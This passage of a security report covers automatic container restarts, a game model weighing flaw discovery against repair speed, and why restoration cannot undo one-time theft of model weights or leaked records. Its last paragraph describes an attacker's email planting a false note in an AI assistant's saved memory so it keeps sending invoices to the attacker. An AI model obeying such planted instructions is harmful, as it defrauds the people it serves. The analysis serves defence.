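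Shortening the 60-second period would reduce the first problem but make overreaction more likely. A counter that rises with each sign of attack and falls slowly might work better, but it would complicate the system. Gijsen and colleagues doubt that replacing the rules with an AI agent would help, and they don't expect any single setting to suit all programs and attacks. They point out that even the human immune system sometimes attacks harmless substances and sometimes lets infections through.

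Even if both mechanisms worked perfectly, restarts would leave the flaw in place, and the researchers write that the contest "would run indefinitely". It ends only when someone patches the flaw or blocks the attack with a firewall rule. An AI system might write the patch, but that carries the risks described in an earlier section.

Restarting a container can make the vulnerability harder to fix, because it destroys evidence of how the attacker got in. Gijsen and colleagues are therefore working on a tool that would save logs and settings before each restart and then suggest changes to the container's image. The tool could not yet reliably choose between several possible fixes.

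The helper and its monitoring tools need protection too, since an attacker who controlled them could switch off the restarts or trigger them at will. Gijsen and colleagues also want a person to be able to turn off the automatic responses and undo their changes instantly. They would mostly keep AI out of the part that restarts containers and use it for slower work, such as designing repairs.

### Is it better to prevent break-ins or to end them quickly?

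A company with a limited budget has to choose between finding flaws before attackers do and ending break-ins sooner. Majumdar and Chavan, whose coverage theorems appear earlier, model this choice as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker sees the investment before deciding how hard to search for a flaw.

The defender finds and removes the flaw at rate *m*. A rate of 2 a month means an average wait of half a month. The attacker chooses an amount of effort *a* and finds the flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* measures how productive the effort is. The attacker breaks in if it finds the flaw before the defender does, which happens with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). The defender then ends the break-in at rate *μ*, so it lasts 1/*μ* on average.

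If the attacker gains *v* for each unit of time inside and pays *c*_A for each unit of effort, their expected profit is

*U*(*a*) = (*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*_A*a*.

To see whether a little more effort is worthwhile, take the derivative:

*U*′(*a*) = *vrm*/[*μ*(*ra* + *m*)²] − *c*_A.

The first term shrinks as *a* grows, so each extra bit of effort earns less than the one before. If even the first bit doesn't pay for itself, the attacker does best by making no effort at all. Setting *a* = 0 turns the first term into *vr*/(*mμ*), and the attacker stays away if this is no greater than *c*_A. The condition for deterrence is therefore

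*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*_A.

Doubling the speed of discovery and doubling the speed of repair contribute equally to deterrence, since only the product matters. If the product falls short, the attacker's best effort gives them a probability of breaking in equal to

1 − √(*mμc*_A/(*vr*)).

In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, *v* = 4, *r* = 1 and *c*_A = 0.25, so deterrence requires a product of at least 16. The defender starts with *m* and *μ* at 1 and loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker is inside. Raising *m* by 1 costs 0.6, and raising *μ* by 1 costs 1.2. The table compares a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can invest in both.

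| | Discovery only | Discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate *m* | 2.78 | 1.21 |
| Repair rate *μ* | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Chance of a break-in | 58% | 58% |
| Average length of a break-in | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Expected time under attacker control | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Total of investment and expected losses | 5.73 | 3.71 |

The second defender has break-ins as often as the first, but they last less than half as long. Faster repair makes a break-in less valuable, so the attacker searches less than half as hard. The defender responds by spending less on discovery, and in this case these two reductions cancel out exactly.

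Faster repair leaves break-ins just as common only because this defender spends less on discovery. Keeping *m* at 2.78 while raising *μ* to 2.30 would cut the chance of a break-in to about 37%, but at these prices it would cost more than it saved. Full deterrence would not be worth the money either, since the cheapest way to reach a product of 16 costs about 4.99, more than the second defender's combined investment and losses of 3.71.

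Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not base them on real attacks, so a company can't use them to decide how to divide its budget. It would also struggle to estimate *v* and *c*_A for attackers it has never met, and real attackers can't see a defender's exact rates of discovery and repair. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter. Making flaws more expensive to find raises *c*_A and makes deterrence easier, while AI tools that make attackers more productive raise *r* and make deterrence harder.

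### What can't restoration undo?

In both games, the attacker's reward grows with the time they spend in control. This fits an attacker who mines cryptocurrency or wants to read a company's email for years. Van Dijk and colleagues say their game models attackers who want lasting control, rather than those with a "one-time mission".

A thief who wants a model's weights needs to copy them only once. A 200-gigabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In the example at the start of this section, resetting the server every 8 hours instead of every 24 cut the attacker's share of the time from 75% to 25%, but the attacker still had two hours at a stretch, enough to copy the file four times. Shorter stays might not prevent the theft either, since the attacker can save each part elsewhere and continue after the next break-in. The developer can't patch a stolen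 copy, just as it can't patch a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, suppose the attacker gains a fixed amount *V* by breaking in, however long they stay. Replacing *v*/*μ* with *V* changes the condition for deterrence to

*m* ≥ *Vr*/*c*_A.

The repair rate *μ* no longer appears, so a company can't deter such a thief by promising to restore the server quickly. It has to find the flaw before the thief does, make the search more expensive or reduce what the thief can take.

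A limit on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of data. If the server can send only one megabit per second, copying the 200-gigabyte file takes about 18.5 days of continuous access. An attacker who controls the server 25% of the time would need 74 days, which gives the company many more chances to notice. The limit does little to protect small secrets, because an attacker can copy a password or a patient's medical record in less than a second.

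Stolen passwords and keys lose most of their value when the owner replaces them, but medical records can't be replaced this way. Van Dijk and colleagues describe encryption methods that change keys at regular intervals so that a stolen key doesn't reveal messages from earlier periods. Some of these methods also protect later periods, with the help of a second machine. However, a new key can't make a message secret again after the attacker has read it.

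Some damage also survives because the owner has to keep the data that contains it. Suppose an AI assistant saves notes between sessions, and an attacker's email gets it to record that invoices should go to a new address. A restart gives the assistant clean software but loads the same notes, so it keeps sending invoices to the attacker. Wiping the notes would also delete everything useful in them. Castro and Liskov's replicas can repair corrupted data by comparing it with copies on other machines, but this wouldn't help if every copy had recorded the same false note during normal operation. The owner would have to keep earlier versions of the notes and work out when the false one first appeared.
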